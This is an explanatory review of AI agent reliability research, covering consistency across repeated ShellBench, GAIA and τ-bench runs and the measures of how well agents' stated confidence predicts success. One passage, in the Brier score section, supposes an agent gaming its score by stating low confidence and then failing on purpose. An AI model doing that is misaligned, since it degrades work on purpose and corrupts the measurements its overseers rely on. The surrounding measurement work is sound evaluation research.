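A ShellBench run passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the note didn't name all the files behind the decision. Some of the inconsistency measured by ShellBench therefore comes from omissions that a user might forgive.

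Averaged over all models and settings, agents passed 42.9% of runs. In sets of three attempts, they passed at least once 59.9% of the time and all three times 26.5% of the time, so the same agent both passed and failed in a third of sets. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest overall accuracy, both passed and failed in 26.3% of sets.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | All three, lowest to highest scaffold | All three, if every task were equally hard |
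|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 37.7–54.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 44.0–53.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 35.0–50.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 42.3–49.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 33.3–51.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.7% | 39.1% | 33.3–44.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 26.0–32.3% | 10.4% |
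| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 16.7–20.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 4.7–10.0% | 0.7% |

The first five models are within four points of each other on all three attempts. With only 100 tasks, a gap that small could easily come from the choice of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra stands out slightly because it loses only 12 points between one attempt and three, compared with 15 for Claude Fable 5.2, but this advantage is far smaller than its lead on Humanity's First Exam. Gemini 4 Carbon is 12 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on that exam but only two points behind on ShellBench. Consistency on simple questions about pictures and text is therefore a poor guide to consistency on longer tasks with files and tools.

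The scaffold can change which model looks most consistent. Among the first five models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score for passing all three attempts in the Claude Code scaffold (44.7%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest (33.3%). In the Codex scaffold, Gemini 4 Carbon rises to 51.0%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the lowest score (44.0%). GPT-5.5's low consistency on GAIA could therefore be partly due to a poor fit with the one scaffold the Princeton study used there.

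Marking also adds some noise. GPT-6.1 Sol marked 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. It agreed with human markers on 89.9% of a sample of checklist items. A typical task has seven or eight items, and a single marking mistake can change the result, so some runs with different outcomes may have been equally good. Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks with human verdicts.

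### Does capability bring consistency?

ShellBench suggests that stronger models pass more often and that their failures also fall more regularly on the same tasks. An agent with the same chance of success on every task would pass three times in a row at the rate in the last column of the table above. An agent that always failed the same tasks and passed the rest would do so at its single-attempt rate. GPT-6.2 Astra passed three times in a row at a rate of 46.7%, which is 69% of the way from the first figure to the second. The six most accurate models are all between 59% and 69% of the way, while the other 13 are between 33% and 52%.

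The pattern also holds between models from the same company. Developers rarely publish model sizes, but price is a rough substitute. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per word as GPT-6.2 Sol and is 69% of the way to fixed failures, while Sol is 59% of the way. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and is 52% of the way, while Sonnet is 40% of the way.

The Princeton researchers report the opposite pattern in their older set of models: smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Because the overall consistency score rises when runs follow similar steps, a model with fewer approaches could score higher even if its results were no steadier.

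The GAIA scores don't support extending this explanation to results. If it held there, agents whose steps vary more would have less consistent outcomes, but the most accurate agent scores only 0.61 for taking its steps in the same order and 0.84 for outcome consistency. Another agent, with 34.4% accuracy, has one of the highest scores for step order, 0.78, and ties for the lowest outcome consistency, 0.58. Varied steps don't indicate a capable model either. Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest of the 15, scores 0.55 for step order, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.53. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 do fit the explanation, since both vary their steps a great deal and have unstable results, but they come from the same developer and run in the same scaffold.

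A simpler explanation is that weak models fail consistently. As a model improves, it starts to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to fail every time. Consistency should then be high for weak agents, lower for mid-level ones and high again for strong ones.

The GAIA results roughly follow this pattern. The three agents with accuracy below 27% have outcome consistency of 0.75 to 0.84. The seven with accuracy between 30% and 55% have consistency of 0.58 to 0.76, and the four above 65% have 0.83 or 0.84. GPT-5.5 is the main exception, because its accuracy is close to the strongest group's but its consistency is near the lowest.

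A weak model can be truly consistent, beyond just failing reliably, and a fairly strong one can be erratic. The intraclass correlation helps show this because it depends less on accuracy, and an agent can't score well on it simply by failing nearly everything. Calculated from the published GAIA scores, it is about 0.7 to 0.8 for the four leaders, 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Claude 3 Haiku, which had appeared to match the leaders, falls to about 0.6. But an agent with only 25.7% accuracy still reaches about 0.7, because the few questions it gets right are mostly the same ones each time.

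It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes an agent more consistent. On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models were more accurate at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, while the one exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. Koc and colleagues give the rate of passing all three attempts only as an average over the effort settings, so their results don't show whether extra reasoning made outcomes more consistent. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, and images caused most of the errors on their exam. Princeton's researchers found reasoning models generally more reliable than other models, although their reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

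### When accuracy is high enough

One objection to measuring consistency separately is that developers who keep raising accuracy will eventually get consistency as well. This is true when accuracy is very high, since outcome consistency must be at least 0.81 at 95% accuracy and at least 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that reliability is independent of capability. They argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within the limits of what it can do. For consistency, "independent" is too strong, because very high accuracy mathematically requires high consistency, and capability and consistency rise together on ShellBench. But at the accuracy agents have now, a capable agent can still be inconsistent. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. None of the 15 Princeton agents averages more than 80% over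 the two benchmarks, and the best model on ShellBench passes only 62.5% of the time.

Even very high accuracy may not be enough for work that involves many steps or repeated requests. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of the prompts on Humanity's First Exam correctly, but it gets at least one of the 16 answers wrong for about one family in thirteen. A model whose errors fell at random would need 99.94% accuracy on single answers to get 16 in a row right 99% of the time.

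## How is confidence tested against correctness?

To test whether an agent knows when it is wrong, researchers let it finish a task, ask how confident it is in its work, and compare its stated confidence with the benchmark result. Each run yields a confidence from 0 to 1 and an outcome of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Researchers can summarize many such pairs in different ways, and different methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

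### Asking the agent

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues end each run's record with a short prompt for the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, replying with only a number. The GAIA prompt covers whether the agent found clear and reliable information, ran into errors, answered in the requested format, found anything ambiguous, and checked several sources. The τ-bench prompt covers errors, unfinished steps, the clarity of the task, the reliability of the information and tools, and any remaining doubts. Both prompts divide the scale into five bands. A score of 20 or less means "very uncertain, likely incorrect", 41 to 60 means moderate confidence, and anything above 80 means very confident.

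A program reads the agent's confidence score and divides it by 100. If it can't find a score, it estimates one using a rule of thumb based on the number of errors during the run. This substitute doesn't measure the agent's own judgement. An agent can find the right answer after several failed web searches, or book the wrong flight without making a technical error.

Suppose the agent books Mia Li's flight to Seattle, the τ-bench task described earlier, but breaks airline policy by using both of her travel certificates. It then rates its confidence in its work at 90 out of 100. The database check marks the run as a failure, so the run has a confidence of 0.90 and a correctness of 0.

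The prompts describe the "confidence score" scale in words, but the measures below treat the score as a probability. A score of 75 may reflect minor doubts rather than an estimated 75% chance of success. Some apparent miscalibration could therefore come from a model's interpretation of the scale.

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and rates its work highly will look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved more noticeably than any other dimension of reliability, mainly because calibration scores rose.

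### Other ways to get a confidence score

Researchers can measure an agent's confidence without asking it. They can calculate it from the model's token probabilities, or look for signs of doubt in the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes before producing each token. Rabanser and colleagues rejected both methods because companies that sell access to frontier models generally hide this information.

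A trained predictor is a separate program that learns from past runs which patterns tend to precede failure. It needs many runs with known outcomes, and developers must train a new one for each model. A judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and rates the work, which adds delay and cost.

People who use frontier models through standard interfaces can make another model call and use it as a judge, so Rabanser and colleagues go too far when they conclude that self-assessment after the task is the only method available to these users.

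In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested confidence against correctness in GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability of success. This extends 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

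Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at several points. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change to the code. In another version of this review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The ordinary review cost $0.23 per task, and the version with the bug search cost $0.52.

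A reviewer's instructions can greatly change its confidence estimate. One task was to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it a 25% chance. The change did fail. A confidence test therefore measures a model together with its instructions, just as an accuracy test measures a model together with its scaffold.

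Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, instead ask an agent how likely it is that a task can be done at all. One of their example tasks is to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An agent can correctly judge that a task is possible and still fail at it, so their results aren't directly comparable with Princeton's.

### Four agents and ten tasks

Most studies summarise the pairs of confidence and outcome with expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the Brier score. The four invented agents below show how these measures differ. Each attempts ten tasks and solves seven. Agents A and B follow an example that Rabanser and colleagues use to explain the Brier score.

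| Agent | Confidence on its 7 successes | Confidence on its 3 failures | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% | 30% | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| D | 80% | 95% | 0.425 | 0 | 0.30 |

Agent B's confidence ratings are the most useful, because a user who checks only the work rated at 30% will catch every failure. The ratings from Agents A and C don't help a user decide which tasks to check. Agent D's ratings are misleading, because they are highest for the three tasks it got wrong.

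### Expected calibration error

Weather forecasters compared stated probabilities with results long before AI agents existed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) grouped 85 forecasts of rain into five bands by stated probability. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

ECE reduces this kind of comparison to a single number. Sakai (2024) calls it probably the most widely used measure of calibration and credits the definition to Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues. Both the Princeton team and Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 calibration paper by Guo and colleagues.

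The calculation starts by sorting runs into bins according to their stated confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten bins of equal width, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Then

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |s − c|

where Σ means adding up over all the bins, n is the number of runs in a bin, N is the total number of runs, s is the share of the bin's runs that succeeded, and c is their average confidence. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Princeton's calibration score is 1 minus ECE.

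Agent B's seven successes fall in the top bin, where its confidence is 95% and its success rate is 100%. Its three failures fall in a lower bin, where its confidence is 30% and its success rate is zero. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125. Agent A's runs all fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its ECE is zero.

By this measure, the uninformative agent A is perfect and scores better than the useful agent B. An agent can score perfectly just by repeating its average success rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), a paper on weather forecasting, also notes that producing calibrated forecasts isn't difficult if they don't have to carry any information.

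Developers can also reduce ECE without making the agent better at recognizing its mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts stated confidence into more realistic values. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, this cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the conversion keeps runs in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the reviews' AUROC of 0.58, which is close to chance. Because the model's confidence barely separates successes from failures, most of the converted values must lie near its 35% success rate, which makes it much like agent A.

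ECE also doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. Agent C has an ECE of 0.25 because it always states 95% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time. An agent with the same success rate that always stated 45% would also have an ECE of 0.25. Users would trust agent C too much and waste time checking the second agent's work. A calibration plot, which shows the success rate at each level of confidence, shows whether an agent's confidence is too high or too low.

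### How the bins change the result

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. Agent D is underconfident on its successes and overconfident on its failures. With ten bins, its successes and failures fall in different bins, and its ECE is 0.425. With two bins, split at 50%, all ten runs fall in the same bin. The average confidence there is 84.5% and the success rate is 70%, so ECE drops to 0.145. Agent B's ECE is 0.125 either way, so using two bins makes agent D look almost as well calibrated as agent B.

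A small change in stated confidence can have the same effect. If agent D stated 91% on its failures instead of 95%, its ECE with ten bins would be 0.413. If it stated 89%, the failures would move into the same bin as the successes, and ECE would fall to 0.127.

Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, because errors that cancelled out within it may then count separately. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found a similar effect in 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The calibration measure they used squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute size. It was zero with one bin and rose as they increased the number of bins to ten, although the forecasts stayed the same.

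Narrower bins reveal errors that wide bins hide, but they also contain fewer runs, so chance affects their results more. An agent that has a 70% chance of success on every task, and always reports 70% confidence, will often solve six or eight tasks out of ten instead of seven. Its ECE over ten tasks will average 0.11, nearly as high as agent B's. Over a hundred tasks in the same bin, the average falls to about 0.04. ECE comparisons are therefore fair only between agents tested with the same bins and similar numbers of runs.

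### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every success with every failure:

AUROC = (H + T/2) / (S × F)

S is the number of successes and F the number of failures, so there are S × F pairs of one success and one failure. H is the number of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, and T is the number in which the two confidences are equal. The invented agents each have 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Agent B gives the success higher confidence in all 21 and scores 1, while agent D gives the failure higher confidence in all 21 and scores 0. Agents A and C each give the success and the failure equal confidence in every pair, so they score 0.5.

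Those scores of 0.5 depend on giving half credit for ties, as Princeton's methodology page does. The formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives no credit for ties, so agents A and C would score 0 under it, the same as agent D.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each point on the curve shows the share of successes and the share of failures with confidence above a given cut-off. The area under the curve equals the result of the pair-by-pair calculation. Weather forecasters use the same kind of curve, which they call the "relative operating characteristic", and Wilson teaches it alongside the Brier score in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*.

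AUROC depends only on how the runs are ranked by confidence, so it can't detect overconfidence. If agent C lowered every confidence estimate by 25 points, it would match agent A, and its ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0, but its AUROC would still be 0.5. An AUROC calculated across many tasks can also be high because the agent recognises hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

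AUROC estimates are imprecise when there are few successes or few failures. Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks, and it solved about 35. The AUROC of the estimates it gave before starting work was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50, which means no ability to tell successes from failures, to 0.75, which is fairly useful. Very accurate agents are hard to assess with AUROC because they have few failures to compare, and it is undefined for an agent that always succeeds.

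### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that wouldn't tempt forecasters to say something they didn't believe. Brier worried that forecasters would either ignore a scoring system or start "hedging" and "playing the system". His solution was to average the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Here the sum covers all N runs, c is the confidence stated for a run, and y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The score is calculated without bins and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Agent A scores 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21, and agent B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.30² = 0.029.

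Brier's example also had ten cases, with rain on three. He added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as modern ones. Always stating a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42, exactly twice agent A's score. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

To see why the score rewards honesty, suppose an agent believes that its work has a probability q of being correct. If it states c, the score it should expect is

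q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The agent's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals q and positive otherwise. An agent that believes it has a 70% chance of being correct can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.27 if it states 95%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The gap between confidence and outcome must be squared so that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Without squaring, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time could expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would get a better (lower) score by exaggerating. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, since agent B could reduce its ECE to zero by saying 70% every time, without revealing anything it knows about which tasks failed.

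The argument holds only if the agent can't influence the outcome after stating its confidence. This is true in the Princeton study, where the agent states its confidence after the run. If developers trained an agent on its Brier score and asked for its confidence before each task, the agent could score well by stating low confidence and then failing on purpose.

### What goes into a Brier score

A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration, from confidence that doesn't separate successes from failures, or simply from the agent's success rate. In 1973, Murphy showed how to divide the score into these parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a shorter derivation. The method groups runs by the exact confidence stated, and then

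Brier score = calibration error − resolution + difficulty

- calibration error = Σ (n/N) × (v − s)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N) × (s − a)²
- difficulty = a(1 − a)

For each group, v is the stated confidence, n is the number of runs and s is their success rate. The agent's overall accuracy is a, and N is again the total number of runs. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the agent's overall accuracy, so it is zero for an agent that states the same confidence every time. Difficulty is greatest when the agent succeeds half the time.

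| Agent | Calibration error | Resolution | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.029 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.063 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.299 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Resolution is similar to discrimination but not identical. Agent D has an AUROC of 0 but the highest possible resolution, the same as agent B's. Work it rates at 80% always succeeds and work it rates at 95% always fails, so its two answers separate successes from failures perfectly, but in the wrong order. The formula counts this reversal as calibration error. If the pattern were dependable, a user could reverse agent D's answers and predict every outcome correctly.

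Zhu and Ebert, who work on evaluating weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. A developer with enough past runs can therefore turn agent C into agent A by adjusting its stated confidence, but can't turn agent A into agent B this way.

Such corrections work less well on new tasks than on the tasks used to make them. Siegert shows that the calibration error equals the improvement from replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed for it. For agents B and D, this replacement would reduce the Brier score to zero, but only on the ten tasks that supplied the success rates. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that calculations from a limited sample overstate what such a correction can achieve.

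Murphy's formula for splitting the Brier score into parts is exact only when all the forecasts in each group state the same value. If researchers use broader bins, the parts no longer add up to the Brier score. In Stephenson and colleagues' Pacific forecasts, the sum was as much as 25% higher than the true score when there were few bins.

### When accuracy improves the Brier score

An agent forecasts the results of its own work, so its accuracy affects the difficulty term. Zhu and Ebert say this term has nothing to do with the quality of a forecast. That is true for weather, because forecasters don't affect the outcome and everyone predicting the same days faces the same difficulty.

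Brier scores depend partly on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between agents. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.05, or 0.95 on Princeton's reversed scale, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its failures from its successes. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence would get 0.79 on the same scale.

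The Princeton study uses only the reversed Brier score as its overall measure of predictability. On Princeton's dashboard, which averages results over GAIA and τ-bench, the most accurate agent (80.0%) scores 0.81 on this measure, while another agent with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.82. The more accurate agent's confidence is less informative, with an average AUROC of only 0.54 compared with 0.74, but its higher accuracy partly makes up for this in the Brier score.

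The Brier score also barely distinguishes between degrees of extreme confidence. A failed task adds 0.98 to the sum if the agent was 99% confident of success, and almost 1.00 if it was 99.99% confident. But 99.99% confidence implies a one in 10,000 risk of failure rather than one in 100, which is a big difference if the agent is making payments or deleting files.

### Selective prediction

A user can accept the work an agent is most confident in and check the rest, a strategy known as selective prediction (El-Yaniv et al., 2010, cited in Rabanser et al.). To test this strategy, researchers rank an agent's runs from most to least confident, then calculate the failure rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, up to all runs. The share of runs accepted is called the coverage, and the failure rate among them is called the risk.

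| Share of work accepted | Failure rate, agents A and C | Failure rate, agent B | Failure rate, agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 43% |
| 90% | 30% | 22% | 33% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Agents A and C rate all their work equally, so a user can only choose at random and should expect 30% of the accepted work to be wrong. Accepting only the 70% of its work that agent B rates highest avoids every failure. With agent D, being more selective raises the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar curve using accuracy instead of the failure rate, so a useful agent's curve rises as it hands off more work.

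These curves can differ even when two agents have the same AUROC. Suppose two agents each solve seven of ten tasks. The first gives its highest confidence to a failure and its lowest to its other two failures. The second agent's results, from most to least confident, are four successes, a failure, a success, two failures and two successes. Both have an AUROC of 0.67, but a user who accepts each agent's four most confident results gets one failure from the first and none from the second.

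The curve is least certain for the most confident runs, which matter most to a cautious user, because there are so few of them. The top 10% of ten runs is a single run, so its failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. With 130 runs, the top 10% is still only 13 runs.

Princeton also reduces the curve to one number, which doesn't count towards its overall scores. It compares the average failure rate across all levels of coverage with the averages for a perfect ranking, which scores 1, and a random ranking, which scores 0. Agent D scores about −1.4, which is worse than random order, although Princeton's methodology page describes random order as the worst case. If the score can't go below zero, agent D will look no worse than agents A and C.

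The curves assume that the user accepts a fixed share of the work. In practice, the user may find it simpler to set a threshold and accept everything the agent rates at 80% or more. The user would then accept all seven of agent B's successes and none of its failures. But with the same threshold, the user would accept nothing from agent A and everything from agent C, including its three failures, even though their selective-prediction curves are identical. A threshold therefore works only if the agent's numbers are roughly calibrated, or if the user has seen enough of its past work to know what they mean.

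## Do frontier models know when they are wrong?

Frontier models' stated confidence is closer to their success rates than it was in 2024, but it still distinguishes failed runs from successful ones only in some cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in the Princeton study, reports almost as much confidence when it fails as when it succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence separates failures from successes well on GAIA, but little better than chance in code review. Most of the newer models tested in autumn 2026 are also overconfident.

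### Nine models on GAIA and τ-bench

Princeton's *Provider* page for Google identifies the Gemini models that appear without names in the dashboard's main tables. The two strongest agents still unnamed are almost certainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their scores fit Rabanser and colleagues' description of the GAIA results, where Opus 4.5 stands out as well calibrated and Opus 4.7 is the only model that is consistently under-confident.

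Higher is better in every column of the table below, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The τ-bench scores for the two Opus models are approximate because they are again worked out from the dashboard's averages.

| Model and release date | GAIA accuracy | GAIA calibration | GAIA AUROC | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench calibration | τ-bench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
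| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 80.7% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 73.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 84.7% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
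| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

### Better calibration, for two different reasons

Calibration has improved most in Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence differed from its success rate by more than 60 percentage points on both benchmarks, while the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on GAIA is 3 points. Rabanser and colleagues take the general improvement as a sign that post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, now reduces overconfidence more effectively.

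Part of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises whenever it succeeds more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this pattern almost exactly. Its calibration is 0.79 on GAIA, where its accuracy is 79.2%, and 0.81 on τ-bench, where its accuracy is 80.8%. Its Brier scores also match those of an agent that is always certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash had worse calibration on GAIA, at 0.63, but that was well above its accuracy of 46.7%, so it must have expressed more doubt.

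Claude Opus 4.5 adjusts its confidence. If it had stated 100% confidence on every GAIA question, its calibration would have been 0.69 instead of 0.97. GPT-5.5 must also have expressed a good deal of doubt to score 0.88 with 62.8% accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.7 is too underconfident on GAIA. It consistently understates its chances, so its average confidence must be about 24 points below its 73% success rate, or roughly 49%. A user who accepted only work rated at 80% or more would reject many correct answers. This usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, but it removes much of the benefit of using an agent. On τ-bench, the same model has the best calibration in the table, with an error of about 6 points, so it is not this underconfident on every kind of work.

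The Brier score allows a stricter test, which compares an agent's confidence ratings with a forecast that always gives the agent's average success rate. Of the 15 agents in Princeton's GAIA results, only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 beat that forecast, and GPT-5.2 about equals it. An agent doesn't know its average in advance, but a company that has kept records of the agent's work does. For the other 12 agents, those records would give the company better forecasts than the agents' own ratings.

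### Gemini 3.5 Flash and the fall in discrimination

In Princeton's results, AUROC averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 0.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini has the highest average accuracy, at 80.0%, but its AUROC is tied for lowest with that of an agent that succeeds on only 27.9% of its runs. Gemini's AUROC is 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, both close to chance.

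A more accurate agent can lose its advantage if its confidence doesn't distinguish well between its correct and incorrect answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash is almost 11 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 on GAIA. But suppose each agent's confidence follows one bell curve for its successes and another, equally wide, for its failures. If a user accepted only the more confident half of each agent's answers, about 87% of Claude's would be correct, compared with 82% of Gemini's. If the user accepted 70% of their answers, the two agents would be about equally accurate.

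On GAIA, each newer model has lower discrimination than its predecessor. Discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, and from 0.80 to 0.63 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even if each of the 165 questions is counted as a single observation. The declines from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro are only 0.03 or 0.04, which could easily be noise.

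Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. The improvement is clearest compared with the oldest models. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.41, which means it tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, from an earlier version of the dashboard, gives that model 0.42. Among the more recent pairs, only OpenAI's improved, from 0.57 to 0.72. Google's Pro model fell from 0.67 to 0.57, and the other two pairs barely changed. With about 78 runs per model, chance could produce any of these recent differences.

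Calibration and discrimination were both slightly worse on average at GAIA's harder levels, but the size of the change varied a lot between models. Reasoning models were not significantly more predictable than other models on GAIA.

### Conflicting accounts of τ-bench

An appendix to the Princeton paper gives a much harsher assessment of the τ-bench results than the dashboard does. According to the caption of its selective-prediction curves, most models' curves are indistinguishable from random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 have a modest ability to pick out their better work. Yet Princeton's page for GPT-5.5 lists an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of either Claude model.

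Both measures come from the same ranking of runs by confidence, so an AUROC of 0.72 can't produce a curve that follows the random line. The small sample could explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 times, which gives its AUROC a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.85. Those failures came from only seven or eight tasks, so the true interval is wider and could include 0.5. But the same reasoning would apply to the two Claude models, which had similar scores and about as few failures.

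The caption is probably based partly on older results. A neighbouring caption describes every agent as severely overconfident on τ-bench, which doesn't fit GPT-5.5's calibration error of 11 points or Claude Opus 4.7's error of about 6. The paper's main text also contradicts both captions by reporting progress on calibration and discrimination. The dashboard's numbers therefore deserve more weight. Five of the nine models in the table have an AUROC of 0.57 or lower, which supports the caption for those models. GPT-5.5's numbers suggest that its confidence is somewhat informative, but they don't establish how informative.

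Faulty answer keys make agents look overconfident, and they can also make discrimination look worse. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the 26 sound airline tasks, also from the earlier dashboard, gives GPT-5.2 an AUROC of 0.75 at its highest reasoning setting. The *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 original tasks gives 0.62.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues' February 2026 study of 100 coding tasks found much more overconfidence than the Princeton study did. After reviewing the finished code, the Gemini 3 Pro agents predicted an average success rate of 77%, but only 22% of the changes worked. The GPT-5.2-Codex agents predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and the Claude Opus 4.5 agents predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

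The table shows the results before the work began, after an ordinary review, and after a review in which the agent had to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues published 95% intervals for seven of the nine AUROC scores.

| Model | Time of estimate | Average estimate | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 |
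| GPT-5.2-Codex | After, hunting for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After, hunting for bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 |
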